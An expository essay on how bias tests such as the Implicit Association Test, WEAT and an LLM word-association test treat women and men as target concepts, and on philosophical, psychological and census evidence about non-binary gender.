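# Binary gender categories as target concepts in fairness research, and the challenge from non-binary understandings of gender

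## What a target concept is in a test for bias

Fairness researchers study whether people and computer systems treat or describe social groups differently. To measure gender bias, they must first choose which genders to compare, and most compare women with men. Some understandings of gender include more than two categories, or allow a person's gender to change over time, and people who hold them have reason to ask what a comparison of women with men measures. Researchers choose the categories when they pick a test's target concepts. A target concept is a category whose associations a bias test measures, such as women, men, flowers, insects, old people or young people.

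In machine learning, "bias" refers to prior information of any kind, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, call a prerequisite for intelligent action. The tests below use the narrower sense from social psychology, in which bias is a systematic difference in how strongly people, texts or computer models associate groups with something. One person picturing one particular engineer as a man does not show this kind of bias, but a tendency that appears across many names and occupations does. The term implies no moral judgment, so a general preference for flowers over insects also counts as a bias.

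Most tests assume that equal association means no bias. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) argue that equality is only one possible reference, and that a researcher could instead measure how far a model departs from labour statistics or from its own training data. A model that links nursing with women exactly as strongly as employment figures would predict is biased relative to equality, but not relative to those figures.

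### The Implicit Association Test

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*. The test uses reaction times to measure how strongly people associate two contrasted categories with an attribute. They explain it with a thought experiment in which you say "hello" to male faces and "goodbye" to female ones, then do the same with male and female names. Mixing the two tasks is easy. If the rule is then reversed for names only, so that "hello" goes with male faces and female names, each task is still easy by itself. But the mixed task becomes slow and error-prone because the link between male faces and male names interferes, and the slowdown is used to measure that link.

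In their definition, the IAT "measures differential association of 2 target concepts with an attribute." The attribute is a scale with two ends, such as pleasant and unpleasant, so every IAT has four kinds of item. That is why Nosek, Greenwald and Banaji (2005), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, can describe the same test as two pairs of contrasted concepts, with male–female and family–career as their example. With names as the items for gender, the family–career version runs like this:

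1. Names appear on a screen one at a time. The participant presses the left key for a man's name and the right key for a woman's.
2. Career words and family words replace the names. Career goes left and family goes right.
3. Names and words alternate. Men's names and career words share the left key; women's names and family words share the right.
4. The names return alone with their keys reversed, so women's names now go left.
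5. Names and words alternate again. This time women's names share a key with career words, and men's names with family words.

The score comes from steps 3 and 5. A participant who sorts faster in step 3 than in step 5 associates men with career and women with family more strongly than the reverse. The 1998 version compared average response times after a logarithmic transformation. Later versions use a score called D, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of all response times in both steps. Some descriptions count seven steps because they list practice rounds separately.

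In *Harvesting Implicit Group Attitudes and Beliefs From a Demonstration Web Site*, Nosek, Banaji and Greenwald (2002) analysed 38,797 usable results from the online gender–career test, collected from 1998 to 2000. Respondents were on average 95 milliseconds faster with the stereotypical pairing, an effect size of 0.72 (by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large). In *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, Lane, Banaji and colleagues (2007) report an effect size of 1.10 for 83,084 tests taken between 2002 and 2006. The scoring method had changed and the respondents were self-selected, so the higher figure is not evidence that the stereotype grew stronger.

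The IAT is a differential measure, so its score gives the difference between two groups and not the level of either. Some researchers had tried to get a separate score for each category by using only the trials that involved it. Nosek, Greenwald and Banaji tested this on four IATs, one of them on gender and science. If the split worked, the score for one category should have tracked people's stated views of that category best, but it did not. The part-scores behaved like the whole score, which means that every response reflects the comparison between the two targets.

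It is less clear what the score reveals about a person. Psychologists long took it as a measure of unconscious personal attitudes. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describe growing support for another view, that the score reflects associations people learn from what occurs together in their surroundings, whether or not they endorse them. If so, researchers should be able to find the same associations in text, without testing participants.

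### The same test on words

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes each word as a point in a space of 300 dimensions, where words of similar meaning lie close together. Caliskan and colleagues used ready-made embeddings from a program called GloVe. Its makers had run it on 840 billion words of web text, counting which words occurred together within a ten-word window. The closeness of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as the angle grows.

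The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) puts this cosine in the place of reaction time. It takes two equal-sized sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For any single word w, the association score is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

Let X be men's names, Y women's names, A career words and B family words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each man's name has an average similarity of 0.40 to the career words and 0.30 to the family words, and that each woman's name has 0.30 and 0.40. Then:

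- s for a man's name = 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10
- s for a woman's name = 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10

The test statistic adds up the scores in each target set and subtracts one total from the other:

s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

With one name on each side the result is 0.10 − (−0.10) = 0.20. With eight on each side it is 0.80 − (−0.80) = 1.60. Because the total grows with the number of names, comparisons between tests rely on the effect size:

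effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the names

Here the difference in means is 0.20. If every man's name scores 0.10 and every woman's name scores −0.10, the population standard deviation across all the names is 0.10 and the effect size is 2, the highest possible value. Scores for real names vary more. If two men's names score 0.15 and 0.05 and two women's names score −0.05 and −0.15, the difference in means is still 0.20, but the standard deviation rises to about 0.11 and the effect size falls to about 1.8. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two sets of names separate rather than how far apart their means are.

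To check whether a result could be due to chance, the researcher pools the names, divides them into two equal sets in every possible way, and counts how often a division gives a larger statistic than the original division. For eight men's and eight women's names, with eight career and eight family words, Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81 and a p-value of at most 0.001. They warn against comparing these figures with those of the IAT, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words, not people. The direction of the result can be compared, and it matched the human finding in every IAT they tried to replicate.

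### Two usages of "target concept"

So far the gender categories have been the targets and career and family the attributes, but published tests don't always assign the roles this way. In the career test of Caliskan and colleagues, men's and women's names are the targets. In their tests on mathematics and science, the academic subjects are the targets, and words such as "woman" and "girl" are the attributes. These roles come from the human studies the researchers were copying, and in part from convenience.

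Swapping the targets and attributes does not change the numerator of the effect size, which combines the same four average similarities with the same signs: men with career, minus men with family, minus women with career, plus women with family. In the invented example, that is 0.40 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.20. The swap does change the standard deviation in the denominator, which now measures scatter among the career and family words instead of among the names. It also changes which words the significance test reshuffles.

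Bommasani and Liang use the term only for the concept whose association with social groups is being measured. In their notation, the groups are G1 (female) and G2 (male), and the target concept T is *scientist*. They define social bias as the difference between a target concept's observed associations with a set of groups and a reference set of associations. Under this usage, "gender as a target concept" would make no sense, because gender defines the groups.

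From here on, a target concept is the category whose associations a test measures, such as women or men, and an attribute is the quality the test pairs with it, such as career or family. This follows the 1998 definition and matches recent practice. The review *Bias in AI systems*, for example, describes WEAT as using male and female names as target concepts and career and family words as attributes. When a study uses gender words as attributes, the gender categories still count as target concepts here.

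### The same test on chatbots

WEAT needs the numbers inside a model, which companies often keep private. Modern chatbots also give careful answers to direct questions. When Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 ambiguous questions that invited a stereotype, 98% of the time it correctly answered that it lacked the information. They therefore built an indirect test that uses ordinary prompts, now called the LLM Word Association Test (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot). Their 2024 preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, called the same procedure LLM Implicit Bias.

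The prompt gives the model a shuffled list of words and an instruction to write one of two names, Julia or Ben, after each. The blogger Jessica (2024), in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, quotes a version whose list includes home, parents, wedding and management. The instruction doesn't mention gender, which enters only because "Julia" is usually a woman's name and "Ben" a man's, and because the model has learned this from text. Other prompts in the set use pairs such as "girl" and "boy", or "aunt" and "uncle".

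The score adds two proportions and subtracts 1. If Julia gets only family words and Ben only career words, the score is 7/7 + 7/7 − 1 = 1. The reverse gives −1, and an even spread gives 0. In a real answer about school subjects, GPT-4 put "girl" after five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" after five of seven sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

The proportions can be calculated in two ways. The formula that Bai and colleagues print divides by the number of words each name received. Apsel and Jones, who reuse the test, describe dividing by the number of words of each kind on the list. The two methods give the same score when the model assigns both names equally often, as GPT-4 did above, and different scores otherwise. If Julia gets three of seven family words and Ben gets six of seven career words, the score is 0.29 by the list count and 0.35 by the printed formula. The direction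 of the bias is always the same.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models for 21 stereotypes taken from human studies: nine on race, five on health, three on religion and four under the heading of gender (career, science, power and sexuality). The models included GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and three of Meta's Llama 2. Using 33,600 different prompts, they found stereotypical bias in 19 of the 21. Individual models' scores varied widely around the averages. In the main run of the preprint, the career score was 0.945 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.762 for GPT-4 and 0.002 for the middle-sized Llama 2 model.

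These scores partly overlap with what WEAT measures. Across individual prompts, GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.36 with a bias measure from OpenAI's embeddings. They also correlated with GPT-4's choices in small decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings or one on management, though the team had written those decisions to mirror the word test. The team cautions against comparing the scores with human IAT scores, and the same caution applies to WEAT.

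The test is still useful for newer models, but their settings affect the scores. Apsel and Jones ran fifteen of the stereotypes on models from 2024 and 2025, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Reasoning cut the average score from 0.589 to 0.181 for Claude Opus 4.1, and the score fell similarly between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its reasoning model o3. Reasoning made no significant difference for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Meta's Llama 3.3. The career–family test with gendered names showed the second-largest reduction of the fifteen, perhaps because the stereotype is so well known that a model can recognise it when it reasons first.

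### What a category needs to serve as a target

None of these researchers sets out a list of conditions for target concepts, but their procedures imply four.

The researcher must list the categories in advance. An IAT participant has two keys, a WEAT has sets X and Y, and the chatbot has two names to choose from. A third group has no key, word set or score of its own unless someone changes the design.

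The categories also need clear boundaries. Greenwald and colleagues stipulate that the faces and names in their thought experiment are "unambiguously male or female", and for their first experiment they chose items that participants would find familiar and could classify without doubt. The scoring depends on this clarity. A participant who thinks a name could belong to either category can show it only by hesitating or by pressing a key that the program counts as wrong, and the 2002 web study excluded anyone with more than 25% errors in a critical block. In a separate analysis of names that both women and men bear, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the percentage of a name's bearers who are women and how female the name's embedding was. A continuous measure like this can represent differences of degree that are lost when names are sorted into X or Y.

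The need for a target concept to be stable is easier to overlook. The IAT subtracts response times in one block of trials from those in another, which makes sense only if "male" and "female" mean the same to the participant in both. An embedding such as GloVe gives each word a single position for the whole body of text, so if a word's use shifted while people were writing that text, its position blends the different uses. Change over time may also have affected the name analysis. It used figures from the 1990 census, and the authors suggest the age of the data as a possible reason why the correlation was weaker than the 0.90 they found for occupations and the share of women in them.

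Last, a test needs something observable to stand in for the category, such as words, names or photographs. In the gender–science IAT, Nosek, Greenwald and Banaji found almost the same effect size with four items per category as with eight (0.97 and 0.96). It fell to 0.85 with two items, and to 0.60 when the category labels were the only items. They recommend a few excellent examples over many weak ones, and note that scores shift when the examples change how people understand the label. For WEAT, the words must also be frequent. When Caliskan and colleagues replicated a test on race, some of the African American names from the original were too rare in 840 billion words of text to use, so they dropped those names and an equal number of randomly chosen European American names. WEAT is therefore hard to apply to a category whose words are few or rare, however strong the prejudice against its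 members.

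## What gender can refer to, and what a non-binary understanding disputes

Bias researchers use names, pronouns and photographs as proxies for gender, but these do not all indicate the same thing. Neither a pronoun, which is part of language, nor a photograph, which records appearance, establishes how the person would describe themselves. People also use "gender" as a polite word for the sex of someone's body, or for the place a society gives to women and men. Two people who disagree about whether gender is binary may mean different things by the word, although some of their disagreements remain once they clarify what they mean.

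### Six things people call gender

The first five aspects in this table follow a list in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026). That list draws heavily on an earlier table about race. The sixth aspect matters most for tests on text.

| Aspect | What it is | What a researcher could look at |
|---|---|---|
| Sex characteristics | Genitals, hormones, chromosomes | Medical examinations or records |
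| Gender identity | A person's own sense of being a man, a woman or some other gender | The person's answer to a question |
| Gender expression | Visible or audible traits, such as clothing and manner, that reflect identity and social norms | The person's appearance and behaviour |
| Perceived gender | The gender that others take a person to have | The observers' answers |
| Social position | How others view and treat a person, and how law and the economy shape that person's life | Pay, rights, treatment |
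| Linguistic gender | Gender as marked in language | Grammar, word meanings, pronouns |

West and Zimmerman (1987) point out in *Doing Gender* that genitals at birth and chromosomes, both accepted criteria for sex, do not always match. In their 2019 review, *The Future of Sex and Gender in Psychology*, Hyde, Bigler and colleagues estimate that roughly 1% to 2% of people have atypical genitals or internal reproductive structures, at least among white populations. They also grant that in most people the gonads and the internal genitals take one of only two forms.

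These aspects of gender can vary independently. Suppose that a woman named Alex applies for a job. The recruiter has only her name, assumes that Alex is a man, and invites her to an interview, where he sees her face and takes her for a woman. Her perceived gender has changed, while her identity, body and name have stayed the same. If he now offers her less than he would offer a man, her perceived gender explains the lower offer. An auditor who sorted the applicants by first name would count Alex among the men, or drop her as ambiguous, and would miss that she was offered less because the recruiter perceived her as a woman.

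A man in the street might harass a non-binary person because he takes them for a woman. Dong and Wang link sexual harassment to visually perceived gender, which in this case differs from the victim's identity. A survey that asks victims for their gender would not count this person as a woman, but a study based on what harassers or bystanders saw would. Both counts can be accurate, but only the study's count reflects the harasser's reason, and only the survey's shows that the person was also misgendered.

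In the sentence "he gave birth", the masculine pronoun is a matter of linguistic gender, while giving birth requires a uterus, which is a sex characteristic. The sentence is true of a trans man who has had a baby, or of a non-binary parent who has had one and uses "he". People who disagree about whether that parent is a man can still agree about the pronoun and the parent's body. A reader who assumes that pronouns indicate sex will think the sentence is a mistake, as will a designer who builds that assumption into a language system. The sentence would not cause this confusion in Hungarian or Turkish, which use the same third-person singular pronoun for everyone.

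*Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) surveys work on gender bias in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. It finds that many papers conflate sex characteristics, social gender and linguistic gender.

### The folk model

The six aspects would not need separating if a person's body always determined their identity, their appearance showed that identity, strangers read it correctly, and the right pronoun followed. In 2018, Os Keyes, who studies gender in computing research, called a view of this kind the "folk understanding" of gender. Devinney and colleagues summarise it as the view that gender is binary, immutable and physiological, meaning that there are two categories, nobody can leave the one they were placed in, and outward physical characteristics decide which one that is.

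"Folk model" is a critic's label that few people would use for their own view, and philosophers who define women by biology need not accept every part of the model. Devinney and colleagues reject it because intersex, trans and non-binary people exist, because many cultures recognise more than two genders, and because people do not classify one another by physiology. The last reason may seem odd, since most people would say they can see whether someone is a man or a woman. West and Zimmerman examined how people make that judgment.

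### Gender as something people do

The sociologists West and Zimmerman distinguish sex, sex category and gender. Sex is a classification by biological criteria that a society has agreed on. Sex category is the classification people use in daily life, where clothes hide most of those criteria. Gender is how a person manages their conduct in light of what others expect from someone in their sex category.

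They explain everyday classification with a borrowed "if-can" test, in which people see someone as a woman or a man if they can, unless something rules it out. In one of their examples, a child looks at a picture of a person in a suit and tie and says that it is a man because he has a "pee-pee". The child has inferred the body from the clothes. Adults do the same, assuming that the hidden criteria would be there if anyone looked.

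The test seldom fails, and people remember when it does. For example, a customer in a computer shop could not tell whether the salesperson was a woman or a man. The customer checked for facial hair and breasts, then considered the salesperson's shoulders, hands, voice and manner, but none of these settled the question. A couple of years later, the customer still remembered being disturbed and hiding the uncertainty for fear of embarrassing the salesperson.

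For West and Zimmerman, gender begins after a person has been classified as a woman or a man. They retell the story of a young engineer who had designed an aeroplane. Custom required the designer to go on its first flight and then give a dinner for the men who had worked on it. Her colleagues urged her not to fly, but she did. She then gave the dinner, paid for it "like a man", and left after the first toasts "like a lady". She was doing gender throughout, even when she broke with expectations, because everyone around her judged her conduct as a woman's.

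A participant who sorts names in an Implicit Association Test makes the same quick default judgment as the customer in the shop, and researchers pick the names so that this judgment never fails. West and Zimmerman's account explains why the sorting is easy without assuming that it reveals anything about people with those names. But they would have misgivings about how the result is used, because they argue that treating gender as a single "variable" leaves researchers unable to see how people use gender to organise separate areas of social life.

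The philosopher Judith Butler's theory of performativity also treats gender as something people do rather than something they are. As Devinney and colleagues present it, repeated acts build up the shared gender categories and people's sense of where they fit. These acts include speech, such as introducing oneself with the name and pronouns one wants others to use. Butler rejects the idea of a stable gender because the same act can mean different things in different times and places, and because a person's performance can change. Devinney and colleagues conclude that a large body of text reflects how its writers collectively produce the categories, not the gender of individuals. On Butler's theory, then, it is reasonable to use a word embedding to study "women" as a category, though it is a poor source of information about any particular woman.

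Hyde and colleagues think gender cannot consist only of doing, because many memoirs by trans women and men describe a sense of being that came first. The writer reaches a turning point, realising that she is a girl or he is a boy, and only then starts to attend to the stereotypes for that gender and feel their pull, without necessarily agreeing with them. The review therefore adopts a model with five separable parts: the category assigned at birth, current identity, roles and expectations, social presentation, and evaluations of the social world based on gender, which include sexism. On this model, bias is part of gender as well as a response to it.

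### Gender as a social position, and as an identity

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, sets aside the question of what people ordinarily mean by "woman" and asks which concept would best help to identify and fight injustice. Her answer defines women by how a society treats them. In slightly simplified form, a person is a woman if:

1. others regularly observe or imagine that she has bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction;
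2. the dominant ideology of her society marks people with those features as belonging in certain positions, and those positions are in fact subordinate;
3. her meeting the first two conditions plays a part in her subordination.

Haslanger defines a man in the same way, with male features and privilege in place of female features and subordination. A person without a female body can count as a woman, since imagined features are enough. An adult female whom nobody subordinated for being female would not be a woman. Haslanger accepts this and hopes for a day when there are no more women, though there would be as many females as before.

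Haslanger adds a definition for particular situations, in which a person "functions as a woman" in one context and perhaps not in another. This closely fits the harassment case. The harasser sees features he takes to be female, he shares an ideology in which people with those features are there for his attention, and the features play a part in what he does. The non-binary person therefore functions as a woman on that street, whatever their identity. In Haslanger's own example, police single out Black men for violence partly because they are male, so in that context they do not occupy the privileged position of men, but they do not become women either. She also leaves room for further genders, including ones without any hierarchy.

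The philosopher Katharine Jenkins objected in 2016 that defining "woman" by social position excludes trans women whom others do not see as women. Jenkins proposed giving gender identity the same standing as social position, so that feminists work with two senses of "woman". Dong and Wang similarly use "woman" to refer to gender identity by default and name any other aspect explicitly.

Talia Mae Bettcher, another philosopher, holds that speakers already use "woman" with several meanings. Mainstream speakers use it in a dominant sense that excludes trans women, while speakers in trans communities use it in a resistant sense that includes them. If Bettcher is right, two people who take the same Implicit Association Test may have different concepts in mind when they sort items under the label "female". Their scores could still agree, because they would put a name like Emily under that label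 with either concept.

### Women as adult human females

Byrne argues in *Are Women Adult Human Females?* that someone is a woman if and only if they are an adult human female. On this view, *woman* is a biological category like *vertebrate*, rather than a social category like *wife* or *firefighter*. Byrne offers six arguments for the definition, but allows that it may be only a very good approximation.

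The argument Byrne finds most compelling concerns vocabulary. English has words for the adult females of many species, such as doe, sow and mare, because farmers and hunters need them. Byrne thinks it would be astounding if English had no such word for our own species, and "woman" is the only candidate. Dictionaries also define "woman" as an adult human female. Byrne calls this weak evidence for the exact definition, but thinks it is hard to reconcile with the idea that *woman* is a social category, since lexicographers would then have made a serious mistake.

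Two more arguments start from what people know. Mitochondrial Eve, the most recent common ancestor of all living humans through the female line, lived over 100,000 years ago. We know almost nothing about her except that she was human and had children, yet we know that she was a woman. People present at a birth learn by looking that the baby is a girl, without knowing how society will treat her.

Byrne then considers swapped roles. In the French short film *Majorité opprimée*, men push the prams and women harass them in the street, and viewers understand that they are watching men in women's roles. On Haslanger's definition these characters would not count as men, because nobody privileges them for being male. In real life, the writer Norah Vincent spent months disguised as a man and joined a men's bowling team, but remained a woman. The sixth argument is that writers often use "woman" and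 "female", or "girl" and "female", interchangeably. Byrne's example is the trans writer Julia Serano, who describes childhood wishes in both terms.

Byrne also argues that the social importance of gender does not show that it is a social category. Peacocks matter in Hindu mythology, but *peacock* is still a biological category.

Kathleen Stock defends the same usage on practical grounds, arguing in *The Importance of Referring to Human Sex in Language* (2022) that people who abandon biology-based meanings of "woman", "man", "girl" and "boy" lose valuable tools for analysis and explanation. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reported in *Law & Contemporary Problems Symposium on "Sex in Law" Publishes Disputed Article* that some student editors resigned from the law journal that published the essay. Stock and Haslanger reach opposite definitions, but both ask what the word should enable people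 to do.

The main reply to Byrne is that "woman" has more than one meaning. Dembroff, in *Escaping the Natural Attitude About Gender*, accepts that speakers sometimes use the word for a person's physiology, but other uses are just as real, and not only in trans communities. A newspaper report on killings of transgender people described nearly all the victims as Black women. Dembroff accuses Byrne of picking the examples that fit, calling them "correct", and then treating the one meaning they support as the one that matters to philosophy. Dembroff also questions whether "adult" is purely biological, since speakers rarely call a fifteen-year-old a woman and often call grown women girls. Dembroff's main reason for answering the argument is that campaigners against trans rights use the phrase "adult human female" as a slogan.

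In *Gender Muddle* (2021), Byrne denies having assumed that only one meaning of "woman" is relevant. Feminist philosophers have long quoted and contradicted one another about women, which makes sense only if they are talking about the same thing, and Byrne claims to use the word as they do. Byrne also argues that Norah Vincent remained a woman, and that this is a fact about her rather than about anyone's choice of words. Byrne takes "adult" to mean what it means in "adult chimpanzee", and says a small adjustment would deal with teenagers. Byrne doubts that a separate resistant meaning exists, but would find it interesting if it did.

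This exchange does not settle whether trans women are women. Heartsilver (2021), in *Deflating Byrne's "Are Women Adult Human Females?"*, contends that Byrne's arguments give no reason to doubt that they are, and Byrne (2022), in *The Female of the Species*, responds to those objections. Byrne points out that his view does not directly conflict with Haslanger's as long as she is only proposing a new use for an old word. The two views do conflict if her definition is meant to capture what "woman" already means, which she later suggested it might.

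The outcome of this debate matters less for a test on text than the debate's intensity suggests. Byrne holds that speakers can use a word in ways its meaning does not allow. A word embedding is built from all these uses, correct or not, so a WEAT measures the associations of "woman" as writers use it, whichever philosopher is right about what it means.

### Five claims in the non-binary challenge

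"Gender isn't binary" can express any of five claims:

1. There are more than two gender categories.
2. The categories overlap, or gender forms a range.
3. A person's gender can change.
4. Nobody can read a person's gender from the outside.
5. A person's gender does not follow from their sex.

The five claims are independent, though people often group them together, perhaps because the folk model contradicts them all. For example, many trans women and men identify wholly with one of two categories. Their lives support the claim that gender does not follow from sex, but are not evidence for or against a third gender. In *Gender Unrealism*, Howard and Laskowski distinguish what the gender categories are from what makes someone a member of one, which is a reason to keep such questions apart. The claims also threaten different things that a target concept needs: a list of categories drawn up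 in advance, clear boundaries, stability and an observable proxy.

Jenkins's definition of identity includes "some other gender", so it almost directly implies that there are more than two categories. Haslanger's account allows for more than two, and so does Butler's, since repeated acts could build up other categories. West and Zimmerman describe a society that recognises only two, but note that other cultures have recognised more. Byrne's thesis is about who is a woman, so it leaves open how many identities there are. It does imply that a non-binary adult who is female is a woman, which many non-binary people would reject. A researcher who accepts that there are more than two categories can add to the list. This is harder when people coin their own labels, because no list made in advance can then be complete.

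The claim about overlap casts doubt on whether gender categories have clear boundaries. Some people describe themselves as a combination of woman and man, and some as neither. One agender respondent quoted by Hyde and colleagues imagined a graph with one axis for how female a person feels and another for how male, and placed themselves close to (0,0). That person would have no position of their own on a single line from female to male, because the midpoint would also have to represent people who feel both strongly female and strongly male. Even Byrne grants that "woman" is vague at the edges. A bias test can tolerate vague boundaries if its items clearly belong to the categories, as the names in most tests do, but its result then covers only people whom those items represent.

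Accounts differ on whether a person's gender can change. West and Zimmerman hold that a person can shift into another sex category, Butler that a performance can vary over time, and Haslanger that someone may function as a woman in one setting and not in the next. Byrne holds that Norah Vincent's months living as a man did not change her gender, and would not have even if she had taken testosterone. A target concept needs a stable meaning, and one person's transition does not change what "female" means to the people taking a test. A change in how a whole community uses the word, of the kind Butler's theory leads one to expect, is a greater threat to that stability. Changes in individual lives matter more for records that permanently assign each person one gender label.

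Of the five claims, the claim that nobody can read gender from the outside depends most on which aspect of gender is at issue. It holds for identity, which a stranger can guess but not observe. It is false by definition for perceived gender, and largely false for Haslanger's social position, which depends on what others see or imagine. Byrne thinks that people can nearly always tell a newborn's sex by looking, but Vincent's disguise worked, so on Byrne's view too an adult's appearance can mislead. The claim threatens the requirement for an observable proxy. A photograph may be a good proxy for how strangers perceive someone's gender but a bad one for that person's identity, so a researcher can judge the proxy only after naming the aspect.

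The philosophers disagree most sharply about the fifth claim. West and Zimmerman, Butler, Haslanger and Jenkins all separate gender from sex, while Byrne and Stock reject the separation for the words "woman" and "man". This claim does not by itself undermine any of the four requirements. A test with the names Julia and Ben runs the same way whether or not gender follows from sex. The claim does affect the choice of data, because a researcher interested in identity can no longer rely on the sex in a birth record, or on a name that parents chose because of that sex.

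### What the psychological evidence supports

Hyde and colleagues describe the gender binary as a core belief that everyone fits one of two discrete categories, plus several assumptions that usually come with it. These are that biology determines a person's category, and that the category is apparent at birth, stable over time, meaningful to the person, and a powerful predictor of their psychology. They argue from five bodies of research that this view is wrong.

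The first concerns the brain. One region of the hypothalamus is on average about twice as large in men as in women, but in about 30% of men it is within the size range typical of women. Daphna Joel, one of the five reviewers, and her colleagues examined more than 1,400 brain scans, using the 7 to 12 features in each data set that differed most between the sexes. They called a value "female-end" if it lay in the most female-typical third of women's values, "male-end" if it lay in the most male-typical third of men's, and "intermediate" otherwise. Between 23% and 53% of brains, depending on the data set, had at least one feature at each end. Only 0.7% to 10.4% had all their features in a single category. The reviewers conclude that most brains are mosaics.

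The figure for consistent brains is weaker evidence than it looks. By definition, only a third of women are at the female end on any one feature. If ten features varied independently among women, about 1 woman in 59,000 would be at the female end on all ten, even if women and men did not overlap at all. The figure for mixed brains is better evidence, because there would be no mixed brains without overlap.

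Mixed features also don't prevent a computer from telling the two groups apart. If the average woman and the average man differ by 0.8 standard deviations on some feature, someone who guessed a person's sex from that feature alone would be right about 66% of the time. With ten such features, all independent, the best guess would be right about 90% of the time. Real features are correlated, so the gain would usually be smaller, but the features together can still be a good clue to a person's sex even if hardly anyone is typical in all of them.

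The second line of evidence is hormonal. Women and men both produce estradiol, progesterone and testosterone. According to the review, average estradiol and progesterone levels are similar in men and in women who are not pregnant, so those two hormones would distinguish pregnant women from everyone else, rather than women from men. Hormone levels also respond to behaviour. For example, testosterone falls in many expectant fathers during a partner's pregnancy. The review says that adult testosterone levels overlap considerably between women and men, but gives no figure. This is its most contestable claim, because the overlap depends on how laboratories measure testosterone, and the most exact blood tests separate most healthy men from most healthy women.

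The third line of evidence comes from studies of how much women and men differ in abilities, attitudes and behaviour. Researchers express the difference as an effect size, here the men's average minus the women's, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In a 2005 analysis, Janet Hyde collected 124 effect sizes, of which 30% were trivial (near zero) and 48% were small (around 0.2). In mathematics, tests of more than seven million American schoolchildren gave values between −0.02 and 0.06, although participants in Implicit Association Tests associate mathematics more strongly with males. Some differences are larger, such as those in pornography use (0.63) and attitudes to casual sex (0.45). Even with ten strongly stereotyped activities, such as boxing and scrapbooking, fewer than 1% of students in one American sample did only the "feminine" or only the "masculine" ones.

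A critic can accept all of these numbers and still hold that there are two genders. If a country sorted its citizens by whether they were born on an odd or an even day of the month, the two groups would be alike in every trait, but everyone would still belong to exactly one of them. Research on brains, hormones and behaviour is therefore evidence against the assumption that a person's category predicts a great deal about them, but it does little to show that there are more than two categories. Nearly all of the studies began by dividing people into women and men, so they could hardly have found others.

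The fourth line, research with transgender and non-binary people, bears directly on the core belief. Some people do not identify with the category they were assigned at birth, and some identify with neither category. The review cites an estimate that 0.6% of American adults, or 1.4 million people, are transgender. It also describes an Implicit Association Test of children's sense of themselves as girls or boys, in which trans girls responded like other girls and trans boys like other boys. The study supports the claim that gender identity does not follow from sex, but it cannot show that there are more than two genders, because the test included only two.

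Defenders of a biological definition reply that none of this bears on sex. An essay published by AEI, an American think tank, objects to the phrase "assigned at birth". It notes that Lonesome George, a Galápagos tortoise, was male although nobody assigned him a sex at hatching, and concludes that the sex binary is not a human invention. Hyde and colleagues have already conceded that reproductive organs generally come in two forms. The remaining disagreement is about how far those forms determine a person's gender, and a study of identity can resolve it only for someone who already counts identity as part of gender.

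Finally, studies in developmental psychology found that children could not reliably tell the sex of other children without cues such as hairstyle and clothing. In classroom experiments, researchers gave pupils T-shirts in different colours. The pupils came to favour their own colour group within weeks when teachers used the colours to arrange desks and activities, but not when teachers ignored them. The reviewers infer that adults teach children to see gender as important by marking it in dress, naming it in speech and sorting by it, and that doing this less would weaken the habit and might even end it.

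The experiments show that sorting by adults is enough to make an arbitrary difference matter to children, but not that gender would stop mattering without the sorting, since gender may have other sources that shirt colour lacks. The reviewers acknowledge that nobody can run the direct experiment, which would mean raising children without gender cues, and that people can recognise the sex of adults without social markers.

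## How social and legal understandings of gender have changed

States also sort people by gender on birth certificates, passports and census forms. Over the past twenty years, several added a third category to those forms, and at least one has since removed it. The way people describe their own gender has also changed, and so has public opinion, though not in the same direction. If researchers repeat a bias test years later and get a different score, the cause may therefore be a change in the bias or in the categories.

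### Categories older than the debate

Some societies have long recognized more than two gender categories. In South Asia, hijras have lived for centuries as neither men nor women, in their own communities led by gurus. Most grew up as boys, and some are intersex. The British colonial government passed a law in 1871 to register and police them. The fa'afafine of Samoa and the muxes of the Zapotec in southern Mexico also mostly grew up as boys, and they take on some of the roles of women.

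Categories such as hijra are not early versions of modern non-binary identity. Being a hijra is partly a social position, since a hijra joins a household with its own rules and ways of earning a living, whereas a person can be non-binary without joining any group. Some hijras also describe themselves as women. Censuses blur these differences when they need a single category. Statistics Canada, for example, counted "Two-Spirit", a term specific to some Indigenous peoples of North America, as a non-binary answer without checking whether the respondent was Indigenous.

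### How many people call themselves non-binary

Canada was the first country to publish figures on transgender and non-binary people from a national census. According to Statistics Canada's *Canada is the first country to provide census data* (2022), 41,355 people aged 15 and over were non-binary in May 2021, or 0.14% of that age group. The share was 0.34% among those aged 15 to 34. The agency suggests that younger people may be more comfortable reporting their gender identity, so the actual difference between age groups could be smaller than the reported one. Of the people who described their gender in their own words on the census form, 70.5% wrote "non-binary", 7.3% "fluid" and 5.1% "agender".

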